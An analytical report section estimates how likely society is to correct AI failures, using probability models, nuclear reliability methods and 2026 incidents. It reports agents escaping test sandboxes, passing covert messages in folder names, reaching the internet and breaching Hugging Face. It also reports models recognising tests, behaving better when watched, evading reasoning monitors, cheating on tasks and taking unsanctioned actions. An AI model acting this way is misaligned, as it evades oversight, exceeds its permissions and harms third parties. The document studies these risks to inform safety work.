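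Suppose the window is equally likely to be 6 or 42 months. Correction always fails in the 6-month window, which is shorter than the lag. The 42-month window leaves 30 months after the lag, so the chance of failure is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. The overall chance of failure is the average of 100% and 8%, which is 54%. Using the average window of 24 months instead gives e^(−1), or about 37%. This is too low because it leaves out the possibility that the window is too short for correction to succeed.

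Now let the window be either 2 or 18 months. Failure is again certain with the short window and has a 61% chance with the long one, for an overall chance of 80%. The average window, 10 months, is shorter than the lag, so a calculation based on it gives 100%. Using the average now overstates the chance of failure because it leaves out the longer window, in which correction sometimes works.

| Equally likely windows | Correct chance of failure | Average window | Chance of failure using the average |
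|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 42 months | 54% | 24 months | 37% |
| 2 or 18 months | 80% | 10 months | 100% |

The principle behind this is Jensen's inequality. If a curve is convex, bending upwards like a bowl, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average point, and if it is concave, bending downwards, the average is at most as high. In this example, the chance of failure is 100% for windows of up to 12 months, then drops steeply and levels off towards zero as the windows get longer. The falling part of this curve is convex, so if every possible window is longer than the lag, using the average window always makes failure look less likely than it is, unless the windows are all the same.

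The curve bends the other way at 12 months, where the flat part meets the falling part. Both examples have one window on each side of this corner, so the inequality alone doesn't settle them and the calculation is necessary. But if the average window is shorter than the lag, the estimate is 100%, which can be too high but never too low.

Half of all corrections in this example take more than about 20 months. If two windows are equally likely and their average is longer than that, using the average always understates the chance of failure. The average implies a failure rate below 50%, but a window too short for any response would contribute 50 percentage points on its own. When the average is between 12 and 20 months, the error can go either way. In general, uncertainty about the window raises the estimated chance of failure for someone who expects plenty of time and lowers it for someone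 who expects too little.

### Time available and time required in nuclear plants

Nuclear safety analysts have long compared the time operators need with the time they have. After an equipment failure in a reactor, for example, the control-room crew may have half an hour to restore cooling before the plant passes a safety limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) describes a current method for estimating the chance that the crew fails. Part of the calculation is Pt, the probability that the time required exceeds the time available.

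The method counts the full time until the plant reaches the desired condition, including the time needed to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do, coordinate teams and carry out the action. Opening a valve takes seconds, but if the plant then needs an hour to cool, that hour counts too. By the same standard, if a legislature passes an AI law and the regulator needs another year before it can enforce anything, that year is part of the response lag.

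The NRC gives an example in which half the crews finish within 20 minutes and 95% finish within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If the time available is fixed at 30 minutes, the chance of running out of time is 0.013%. If it varies according to a lognormal distribution, which is skewed towards long times, the chance is 0.29%, about 22 times as high. A Weibull distribution fitted to the same two percentiles has more very short times and gives 2.5%, nearly nine times the lognormal result. The NRC suggests the lognormal as a starting point but says there isn't enough information to recommend a particular distribution for the time available.

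The NRC warns that using a single value for the time available makes Pt too low. This is true in its example, where operators usually have time to spare, but not in general, as the windows of 2 and 18 months show. Methods designed for well-prepared crews can therefore have the wrong bias when applied to a problem where people may usually be too late.

The NRC also estimates the chance that people fail even with enough time, for example because they misunderstand the problem. It calls this Pc and combines the two as follows:

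P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

The constant-rate race has no equivalent of Pc, because correction always succeeds eventually if loss of control doesn't come first. But some AI failures may remain unsolved however long people work on them, or developers may hide the symptom without fixing the cause. Suppose Pc is 20% and Pt is 25%. The total is 1 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 40%, the same as Carlsmith's number. Slowing AI progress enough to give people unlimited time would reduce it only to 20%. If Pc were zero and Pt were 40%, the total would also be 40%, but the same delay would reduce it to zero.

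Older methods rely much more heavily on time. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) reviews several, including one called HCR/ORE, which uses response times from crews in reactor simulators. Its formula is

P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ(ln(Tw/T½)/σ)

Tw is the time available for diagnosis, T½ is the median response time, and σ measures how much response times vary. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If the time available equals the median response time, the chance of failure is 50%. If it is twice the median, the chance of failure depends heavily on σ. For control-room actions, one analysis of simulator data found a σ of 0.28, which means that one crew in twenty takes at least 1.6 times the median, and the chance of failure is 0.7%. With a σ of 1, one crew in twenty would take more than five times the median, and the chance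 of failure would be 24%.

The NRC cautions that 0.28 may be too optimistic even for work elsewhere in the same plant. Society's response times to AI would surely vary more, since societal responses range from a quick product recall to decades of argument over something like climate change. So knowing the typical response time would not be enough, even if someone could measure it.

The 2006 review also found weaknesses in the methods themselves. According to the NRC, HCR/ORE essentially assumes that a crew will reach the correct diagnosis if it has enough time. The method's documentation warns that extending the curve to long periods "could be extremely optimistic", because the calculated chance of failure keeps falling towards zero even though a crew that has made a mistake may not correct it. An earlier version adjusted the results for training, stress, operator experience and the quality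 of the controls, but simulator experiments didn't support those adjustments and the developers dropped them. The curves in another method, ASEP, are based on the judgement of its author, who called them "speculative".

These problems would be worse for AI because nobody can run many societies through the same takeoff. Nuclear analysts can run many crews through the same simulated emergency, and they still couldn't confirm several plausible influences on response time. The NRC also says that opportunities to correct an error are never truly independent, whereas using a constant value of c means treating each month as an independent chance. A government that misreads one AI incident may misread the next for the same reason, so c could fall as time passes without a solution.

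### What estimates of takeoff length imply for the window

The length of takeoff is the closest published estimate of the time available for correction. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson modelled takeoff in detail, based on the computing power needed to train AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* summarises his central estimate as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

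Davidson's results depend on what he measures and assumes. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he also measures takeoff from the point where AI can do 20% of AI research and development to the point where it can do all of it. He gives about a 10% chance that this takes less than one year, 30% for under three years and 70% for under ten. For jobs across the whole economy, if training artificial general intelligence took about 10^31 calculations instead of his median of 10^36, his probabilities of a takeoff in under one, three and ten years would become 40%, 70% and 90%.

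As a rough calculation, suppose the window is as long as takeoff, and correction again takes 12 months plus a random delay averaging another 12. Under his odds for AI research, the chance of failure is then between 13% and 35%, depending on where the lengths fall within each range. Under the odds for the economy with the lower training requirement, it is between 44% and 73%, although society's response is the same in both cases. Using only his central estimate of three years would give 14%.

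The window could also be longer or shorter than takeoff. It would be longer if weaker systems failed visibly before takeoff began, or if AI systems needed years after takeoff to turn their abilities into control. It could be much shorter for Carlsmith's fifth premise. If a three-year takeoff ended in loss of control and the damage reached a trillion dollars in month 30, people would have six months left. Fast progress can also shorten the window without changing when takeoff ends. Carlsmith points out that a lead of a few months is a much larger advantage when capabilities grow quickly, and a dangerous system could hold that lead.

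More recent forecasts still allow for a very short window. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI advancing from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence within months during 2027, though its forecasts are very uncertain. If the window lasted six months and an adequate response took at least a year, correction would be certain to fail. Only preparation that shortened the lag, or a decision to slow development, could help, because a higher rate of correction after the first year would come too late.

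The same forecasters' newer *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) predicts that AI will fully automate coding about three to five years later than their earlier model did, in large part because they now expect AI to speed up AI research less before that point. This revision moves the predicted start of takeoff but implies little about its length. A later start would give people more time to prepare, which could shorten the response lag, but a short takeoff would leave just as short a window in 2035 as in 2027.

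Even the dates are very sensitive to individual assumptions. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether the length of the tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. METR's own model has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032. A model with fewer parameters is easier to check, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about the speed of takeoff, and Carlsmith was right to call the timescale of takeoff "a very open question". A forecaster who uses these models to estimate the probability of failed correction should therefore calculate it separately for windows of a few months, a few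 years and more than a decade before averaging the results.

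## Capability: how the chance of correction changes as systems grow stronger

The time people have to correct an AI system and the time they need both depend on how strong the system is. One alert engineer may be enough to stop a weak agent that tries to copy itself. A system that hacks and plans better than its overseers could hide for longer and spread further before anyone acted, but by then the overseers would probably have stronger tools too. Capability also affects how likely serious failures are. It therefore connects the fourth and fifth premises of Carlsmith's argument, and someone who estimates them separately can get the wrong overall probability even if each estimate looks reasonable.

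### What each side gains

Since a stronger system can better foresee what people would catch, its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it is safe. Carlsmith compares this to the way adults easily spot children's lies but would find it much harder to spot the lies of adults far cleverer than themselves. A laboratory that has learned to catch crude deception in weak systems may not be able to catch skilful deception in strong ones, and a deceptive system has a reason to let the laboratory believe its methods still work.

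Stronger systems can also do more damage, which correction then has to undo. A system that could hack, buy or rent more computers could run many copies of itself, and he thinks the copies might coordinate much better than groups of people do. It could also get people to help it by paying, persuading or threatening them.

Even stronger systems would face limits. Companies, banks and governments monitor many of the places where a system would have to act, and large factories or research projects are hard to hide. A system that outperforms the best individual hacker may still lose to a large organisation with the best available technology. Carlsmith warns against assuming that a "better than human" system can do anything.

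He also points out that a system's success depends on the opposition it faces as well as on its own abilities. Defenders could use AI tools against it, including narrow ones that don't make plans. Several power-seeking systems might also get in each other's way, although they might cooperate.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for strengthening this opposition. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI capabilities that already exist and are spreading. It describes a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. Every incident people notice adds evidence to this cycle. But the paper also warns that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and notes that society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were well understood.

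One recommendation is to give defenders a head start by using the most advanced AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in software before weaker, widely available systems can exploit them. This should help against criminals who use older models. It would help much less if the dangerous system were itself the most advanced one, because defenders would have nothing stronger to use against it, and their best tool might be another copy of the same model.

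### What would make one side outrun the other

A simple model shows why the speed of improvement matters more than the level of capability. Let A be the strength of the dangerous systems and D the strength of the defences, and suppose the odds of failed correction are A to D. The probability of failure is then A/(A + D), the same form as in the race between two constant rates. If the defences start out four times as strong as the dangerous systems, the probability of failure starts at 20%.

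If the dangerous systems and the defences double in strength at the same rate, the chance of failure stays at 20% however capable they become. If the dangerous systems double every six months and the defences every twelve, the chance of failure rises to 33% after one year, 50% after two and 67% after three.

Defenders can also fall behind when their technology improves just as quickly, because organisations need time to buy, test and install it. Suppose they always use defences that are six months old:

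| Both sides double every | Chance of failure with no delay | With defences six months old |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20% | 26% |
| 6 months | 20% | 33% |
| 3 months | 20% | 50% |

The same delay raises the chance of failure more when progress is faster. A head start lowers that chance. If strength doubles every six months and defenders get each improvement six months before attackers do, the chance of failure falls to 11%.

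The model is crude because it treats strength as a single quantity. In practice, an attacker may need only one neglected computer, and a defence that works for a bank may be useless to a hospital that can't afford it. But the model shows that stronger AI could make correction easier or harder, depending on who can use the new capabilities first.

### Two worlds with the same averages

Suppose that Carlsmith's first three premises are true and that AI systems are equally likely to be moderately strong or very strong. If they are very strong, high-impact failures are more likely, and correction is also more likely to fail.

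| World | Chance of high-impact failures | Chance that correction then fails | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately strong systems | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Very strong systems | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Average | 65% | 40% | 33.5% |

The averages in the first two columns match Carlsmith's figures for the fourth and fifth premises. Multiplying them gives 26%, but the true chance of both is 33.5%. The product is too low because most of the high-impact failures happen in the world where correction is hard. Once such failures have occurred, the probability of being in that world rises from 50% to 0.45/0.65, or about 69%. The right number for the fifth premise is therefore 0.335/0.65, or 51.5%, which would raise his total from 5.1% to 6.6%.

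His 40% could still be right, since he defines it as conditional on the damage. The product is too low only if someone reached 40% by treating the two worlds as still equally likely after the damage.

The bias can also go the other way. If high-impact failures have a 90% chance in the world with moderately strong systems and a 40% chance in the other, the averages are still 65% for failures and 40% for the fifth premise. But the true chance of both is now the average of 9% and 28%, which is 18.5%. The right number for the fifth premise falls to 28.5%, and the total to 3.7%.

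The difference between the true chance and the product is the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same worlds. Write F for the chance of high-impact failures in a given world and C for the chance that correction then fails. Then

average of (F × C) = (average F × average C) + Cov(F, C)

The covariance is the average of (F − average F) × (C − average C) across the worlds. In the original example, this product is (−0.25) × (−0.30) in the world with moderately strong systems and 0.25 × 0.30 in the other. Both equal 0.075, so the covariance is 0.075, which is the gap between 26% and 33.5%. Swapping the failure probabilities changes the covariance to −0.075.

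Dividing the formula by the average F gives the correct number for the fifth premise:

P(correction fails, given high-impact failures) = average C + Cov(F, C) / average F

The correction term is zero if either probability is the same in every world, and small if both vary only a little. Halving the spread of both F and C would cut the covariance to a quarter and lower the true chance of both from 33.5% to about 28%.

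### Which pattern the arguments support

Most of the arguments point to a positive covariance, in which case multiplying the averages underestimates the risk. Causing a trillion dollars of damage takes considerable ability, and much of that ability would also help a system resist correction. A society that ignores warning shots is also more likely to suffer a major failure and is probably worse at dealing with one.

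There is also reason to expect a negative covariance, because weak systems may fail often and openly while correction is still easy. Few of those failures would cost a trillion dollars, though, so they mostly affect the number of warning shots rather than the probability of the fourth premise.

A better reason is that the strongest systems may be patient. A system that can tell its attempt at power-seeking would probably fail has a reason to wait, and it might cause no major damage before 2070. Suppose we add a third, equally likely world in which very strong systems wait. The chance of high-impact failures there is only 30%, but correction fails in 90% of those cases. Across the three worlds, the chance of high-impact failures averages 53.3% and the chance that correction then fails averages 56.7%. Multiplying these averages gives 30.2%, while the true chance of both is 31.3%. The covariance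 almost disappears, even though correction still gets harder as systems get stronger.

A positive covariance still seems the better starting assumption for Carlsmith's premises, because his threshold already excludes most failures of weak systems. But someone who expects the most capable systems to be very patient should adjust less, or not at all.

### Safeguards that fail for the same reason

The same problem arises when people combine safeguards meant to catch a dangerous system. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

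A small shared weakness is enough to remove most of the benefit of having many safeguards. Suppose there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten safeguards at once, and that otherwise they fail independently. The chance that all of them fail is then about 1%, a hundred million times what it would be without the shared weakness. Adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness wouldn't bring it below 1%.

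Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for making AI systems safe through training and design. They asked whether each technique would still work under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in capability or a system that pretends to share its developers' goals. The cheap techniques that fit easily into current training methods, including training on human ratings, had almost all their weaknesses in common. Six of the seven techniques could fail if systems carried the wrong lessons from training into new situations. More expensive techniques had fewer weaknesses, but competing companies have less reason to use them.

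Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It leaves out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which are much of what correction would rely on, but their reasoning applies to those safeguards too. A system that can recognise when it is being tested might pass tests by its developer, a government institute and an outside auditor for the same reason. Counting these as three independent checks would greatly overestimate the chance of catching a problem.

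Failures that share a cause can also be easier to correct, because one repair may fix several of them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes such a case from 2026. Several AI developers disclosed that models had reached real computer systems during security tests that should have been isolated. Irregular, a company that supplied test environments, traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to a single fault, which it then fixed.

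### Can people still detect misbehaviour?

Measurements from 2026 support the claim that newer models are better at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that this ability increases with each generation of its models, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Anthropic reports a similar trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which signs of test awareness inside the model were linked to one of its choices, which was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or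 in which direction.

The evidence is mixed on whether correction becomes more or less likely as systems grow stronger. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task that tempts models to cheat. When the models were told that the task was part of a benchmark, the newer version's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older version's fell only from 57% to 53%. A developer who tested the newer version under obvious test conditions would therefore have seen about a fifth of the cheating. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

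In a study of six OpenAI models, awareness of being tested instead made the models look less safe than they were. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a safety test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real use. The models stated that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases but only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, yet they behaved worse in the test. Infobae reports that this may be partly because many of the models misunderstood the test. Those that correctly guessed what it measured succeeded 61.3% of the time, whereas those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the real cases only roughly matched the test cases.

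The tendency to behave differently under observation doesn't simply grow with a model's size. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment on ten mostly older models, which followed a rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told that someone might be monitoring their answers. The model with the largest gap was much smaller than another with less than half that gap. Greater capability may enable a system to behave differently under observation, but its training seems to affect whether it does.

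These results make a falling rate of visible failures hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases and tests reveal half of this, so the measured rate is 5%. If the next model's measured rate is 1%, its real rate may have fallen to 2%, or it may still be 10% with tests now revealing only a tenth of it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports a test by the start-up Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any model. That could be real progress, but OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in its predecessor. Visible warnings still appear elsewhere in the industry, since another company's model cheated in 62.8% of cases.

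Developers can also look for problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch an AI system are weakening. OpenAI's safety documentation, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. thezvi thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

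This weakens one of the earliest opportunities for correction, before a system has done anything harmful. We can infer less from it about later opportunities, when investigators would also have network records, missing money and reports from victims as evidence. Defenders also have new tools. OpenAI has given AI auditors large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour, and Infobae reports that they found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. But we can't infer from these discoveries how much the auditors missed.

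The 2026 security-test incidents are a rare case in which others could later check whether the victims had noticed them. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations it contacted hadn't detected the activity, according to SC Media. Correction worked because Anthropic had kept records of what its models did. A system running on computers outside its developer's control might leave no such records, and its victims might be the only people able to notice.

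### Attack and defence in computer security

The clearest evidence of rising capability comes from computer security. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took control of their target in every completed run. Mathur counts 23 such runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

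The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as describing these results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money or human guidance might improve them. In other ways, the test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safeguards were off, some standard protections were missing, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Most importantly for correction, the network had automated protection but no security team to notice the intrusion and respond.

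The test therefore shows that AI can break into a well-protected network, but not that it can stay there once people start looking for it. The models were also following instructions, so their success isn't evidence that they would seek power on their own. Taking over one small network also falls far short of spreading through the world's computers faster than people can remove the copies.

There is no equally direct measurement of defence. Bernardi and colleagues argue that advanced AI could help defenders, but they don't measure how much. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects attacks like these to be detectable, but says this helps only if defenders react in time. The centre advises organisations to repair exposed systems within hours rather than days, and it expects models that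 anyone can download to have the same capability during 2027. Defenders could use such models to find weaknesses in their own networks before attackers do. Whether defenders gain more than attackers will depend largely on how quickly ordinary organisations can make repairs.

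## Feedback: how incidents, responses and later risk affect one another

The response to one AI failure affects how likely the next one is, how serious it is, and how well prepared people are for it. For example, if a company closes the route by which an AI system escaped from a test, its next system will need another route, and the company may also change how it trains that system. Carlsmith calls these effects corrective feedback loops, though a bad response can also make later correction harder.

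An incident makes later systems safer only if several steps succeed. Someone has to detect the incident and tell the people who can act on it. Investigators have to find the cause. A company or government then has to choose a response and enforce it, and the response has to change how developers build or use their next systems. If detection, disclosure, attribution, decision and enforcement each succeed 80% of the time when the earlier steps have succeeded, all five succeed only 0.8^5, or about 33%, of the time. Each step also adds to the response lag.

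### Three incidents that start from the same number

Suppose a dangerous fault in AI systems can cause up to three incidents, each more serious than the last. After each incident, society tries to correct the fault. The incidents continue until a correction removes it, and humanity loses control if all three corrections fail. The first correction has a 30% chance of success.

| After a failed correction | Chance of adequate correction at each incident | Chance that all three fail |
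|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 30%, 30%, 30% | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% |
| Society gets better at correction | 30%, 50%, 70% | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% |
| Society gets worse at correction | 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 50% |

The first incident looks the same in every row, but the chance of losing control varies by a factor of almost five. A single number could still be right for the whole series, but it would be 34%, 10.5% or 50% depending on how society changes between incidents. Someone who imagines one incident and one response, and judges that correction would fail 70% of the time, hasn't estimated any of these numbers.

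The chance that society corrects an incident can fall from one incident to the next even if society isn't getting worse at responding. Suppose our institutions are equally likely to be good ones, which correct each incident 50% of the time, or bad ones, which correct it 10% of the time. The chance of correcting the first incident is 30%. But bad institutions fail more often, so a failure is evidence that ours are bad. After one failure, the chance of correcting the next incident is 24%, and after two it is 19%. Three incidents in a row go uncorrected 43% of the time, compared with 34% if the chance of correction were known to be 30% each time.

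People who have just failed to correct an incident therefore have two reasons to change their estimate of whether they will correct the next one. They may have learned something that will help, but the failure is also evidence that they are prone to failing. Which reason matters more depends on how they used the information from the incident. In 2026, one company published a fairly detailed account of how it had used such information.

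### The weeks before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack back to 12 May, when an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but they gradually turned the store into a message board. By 26 May, some of them had also used it to reach the internet.

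A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board, or why it mattered, when they dealt with a related security problem in early July.

The company's technical report describes a clearer missed opportunity. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The response failed at this decision, after the activity had been detected and traced to its source.

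On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the store crashed it. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, then resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet. They had also rebuilt the message board by writing messages in folder names instead of in files. On 11 July, they were running commands on Hugging Face's production servers.

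Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents breaking into its own systems, and on 20 July the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version that was still in use.

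This was a fast response once OpenAI knew what had happened, but 23 days had passed since the alert on 27 June. The response only required one company to stop one of its own tests, without any change to laws or international agreements.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often wrote down what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from investigating this breach, so we can't judge from the same incident how well they would detect a different one.

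Outside scrutiny of the early warnings was limited too. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to review the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes OpenAI's decision on 27 June, so the public account of that decision comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

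### How one incident affects the next

The early repair in July is close to what Carlsmith calls a band-aid. It closed particular routes to the internet but didn't change the agents' tendency to look for such routes. Training may even have strengthened that tendency. OpenAI later found that attempts to search for hidden files, inspect network settings and test the limits of tools had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training then reinforced this behaviour. The agents that rebuilt the message board had also trained while the earlier one was open. Missing an incident can therefore make the next one more likely, because the next system may have learned from behaviour that nobody stopped.

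OpenAI's disclosure of its incident led Anthropic to discover failures that it would otherwise have missed, at least for longer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the announcement prompted the company's own review in July, which found the three cases in which Claude models had reached real systems.

Anthropic also used OpenAI's published details to investigate the cause. It trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating, then put that model into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This supports the theory that rewarding cheating contributes to such attacks, which means developers can fix training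 environments that reward it as well as make test environments harder to escape. However, all the attacks in the experiment were simulated, and Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's next models improved. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the cybersecurity exercise behind the July attack. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. But newer models are better at recognising tests, so the true improvement may be smaller. It may also be limited to situations like the one in July.

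Another OpenAI research model reached the internet in September by using a configuration error. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that the model's access was limited and that OpenAI contained the incident. The outcome was much better than that of the July attack, but the summer's repairs hadn't removed every route to the internet.

Even a company that wants to fix the underlying problem can fall behind. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to them for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Flawed environments still got through afterward, in some cases because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. If faster development produces more warnings than people have time to examine, better detection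 alone won't get more problems fixed.

Attention also fades between incidents. Suppose a legislature has a 40% chance of passing an adequate law right after a serious incident, and that this chance halves every six months as people move on to other problems. A bill that takes a year to prepare would have only a 10% chance. A smaller incident just before the vote might then improve the bill's chances more than the large one that prompted it. Preparing laws before an incident therefore has some value, even if nobody can pass them yet.

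Competition can also weaken the response. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says that its other security measures have caused great cost and delay. A competitor without these measures can move faster. It can also present another company's caution as a sign of a worse product. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training for several weeks. A company that expects competitors to use its problems against it has less reason to report them.

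Other organisations can reduce the risk without waiting for developers to agree. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish avoidance, which makes a harmful use of AI harder or more expensive, from defence, which prevents that use from succeeding, and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. After an AI system attacked a power grid, for example, other operators could share information about the attack and prepare to repair their networks more quickly. These measures would help even if the next attack came from a model whose developer had ignored the first. Operators can also prepare before any attack by keeping spare equipment.

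But people still have to put a fix into use. While testing its defences in the autumn, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times reports that someone had corrected the underlying error in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. Nobody released a new version at the time, so for months the correction didn't protect Brotli's users.

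### Pauses, restarts and the role of governments

The companies' responses in 2026 included delays. In August, OpenAI's internal tests suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, meaning roughly that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own safety rules required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI also applied lessons from the July attack to Astra, although Astra hadn't taken part in it.

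The September incident led to another pause. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI says it had teams of agents attack its defences during the pause. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from isolated environments and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training 11 days after the pause began.

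| Date in 2026 | Company | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Freezes changes to its training environments for about a month | Anthropic |
| 27 June | OpenAI | Allows a cybersecurity test to continue after tracing an alert to it | OpenAI |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI | Repairs the package store and resumes testing | OpenAI |
| 20–25 July | OpenAI | Blocks the test behind the Hugging Face attack, then stops training and running the main research model involved | OpenAI |
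| By 31 August | Anthropic | Pauses cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training, then resumes the tests and most of the training | Anthropic |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Slows Astra's development and release | Axios |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Pauses reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and holds back its largest planned run | OpenAI |
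| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarts the large run | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI | Judges Astra's safeguards good enough for release | OpenAI |
| About 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Pauses training of its most capable models, then resumes it | Asianet Newsable |

Most of these interruptions lasted weeks. That may be long enough to isolate a network or add a monitor, but a company can't solve the general problem of controlling an AI system's objectives in 11 days. Short pauses are therefore evidence that developers can repair particular faults quickly, but they provide much less evidence about faults that nobody knows how to repair.

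The pauses were also narrower than they can sound. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) refers to a temporary halt in AI training. Anthropic says it paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for models it hadn't yet released. A forecaster who counted the halt as a company-wide shutdown would overestimate Anthropic's response.

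In these cases, governments helped find problems, but the companies decided what to do about them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cybersecurity tests. Most were by Claude Mythos 5, and they included attempts to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into a public software project. The US government heard about the Astra delay because OpenAI chose to tell it, according to a White House official. OpenAI also decided when its safeguards were good enough to release Astra.

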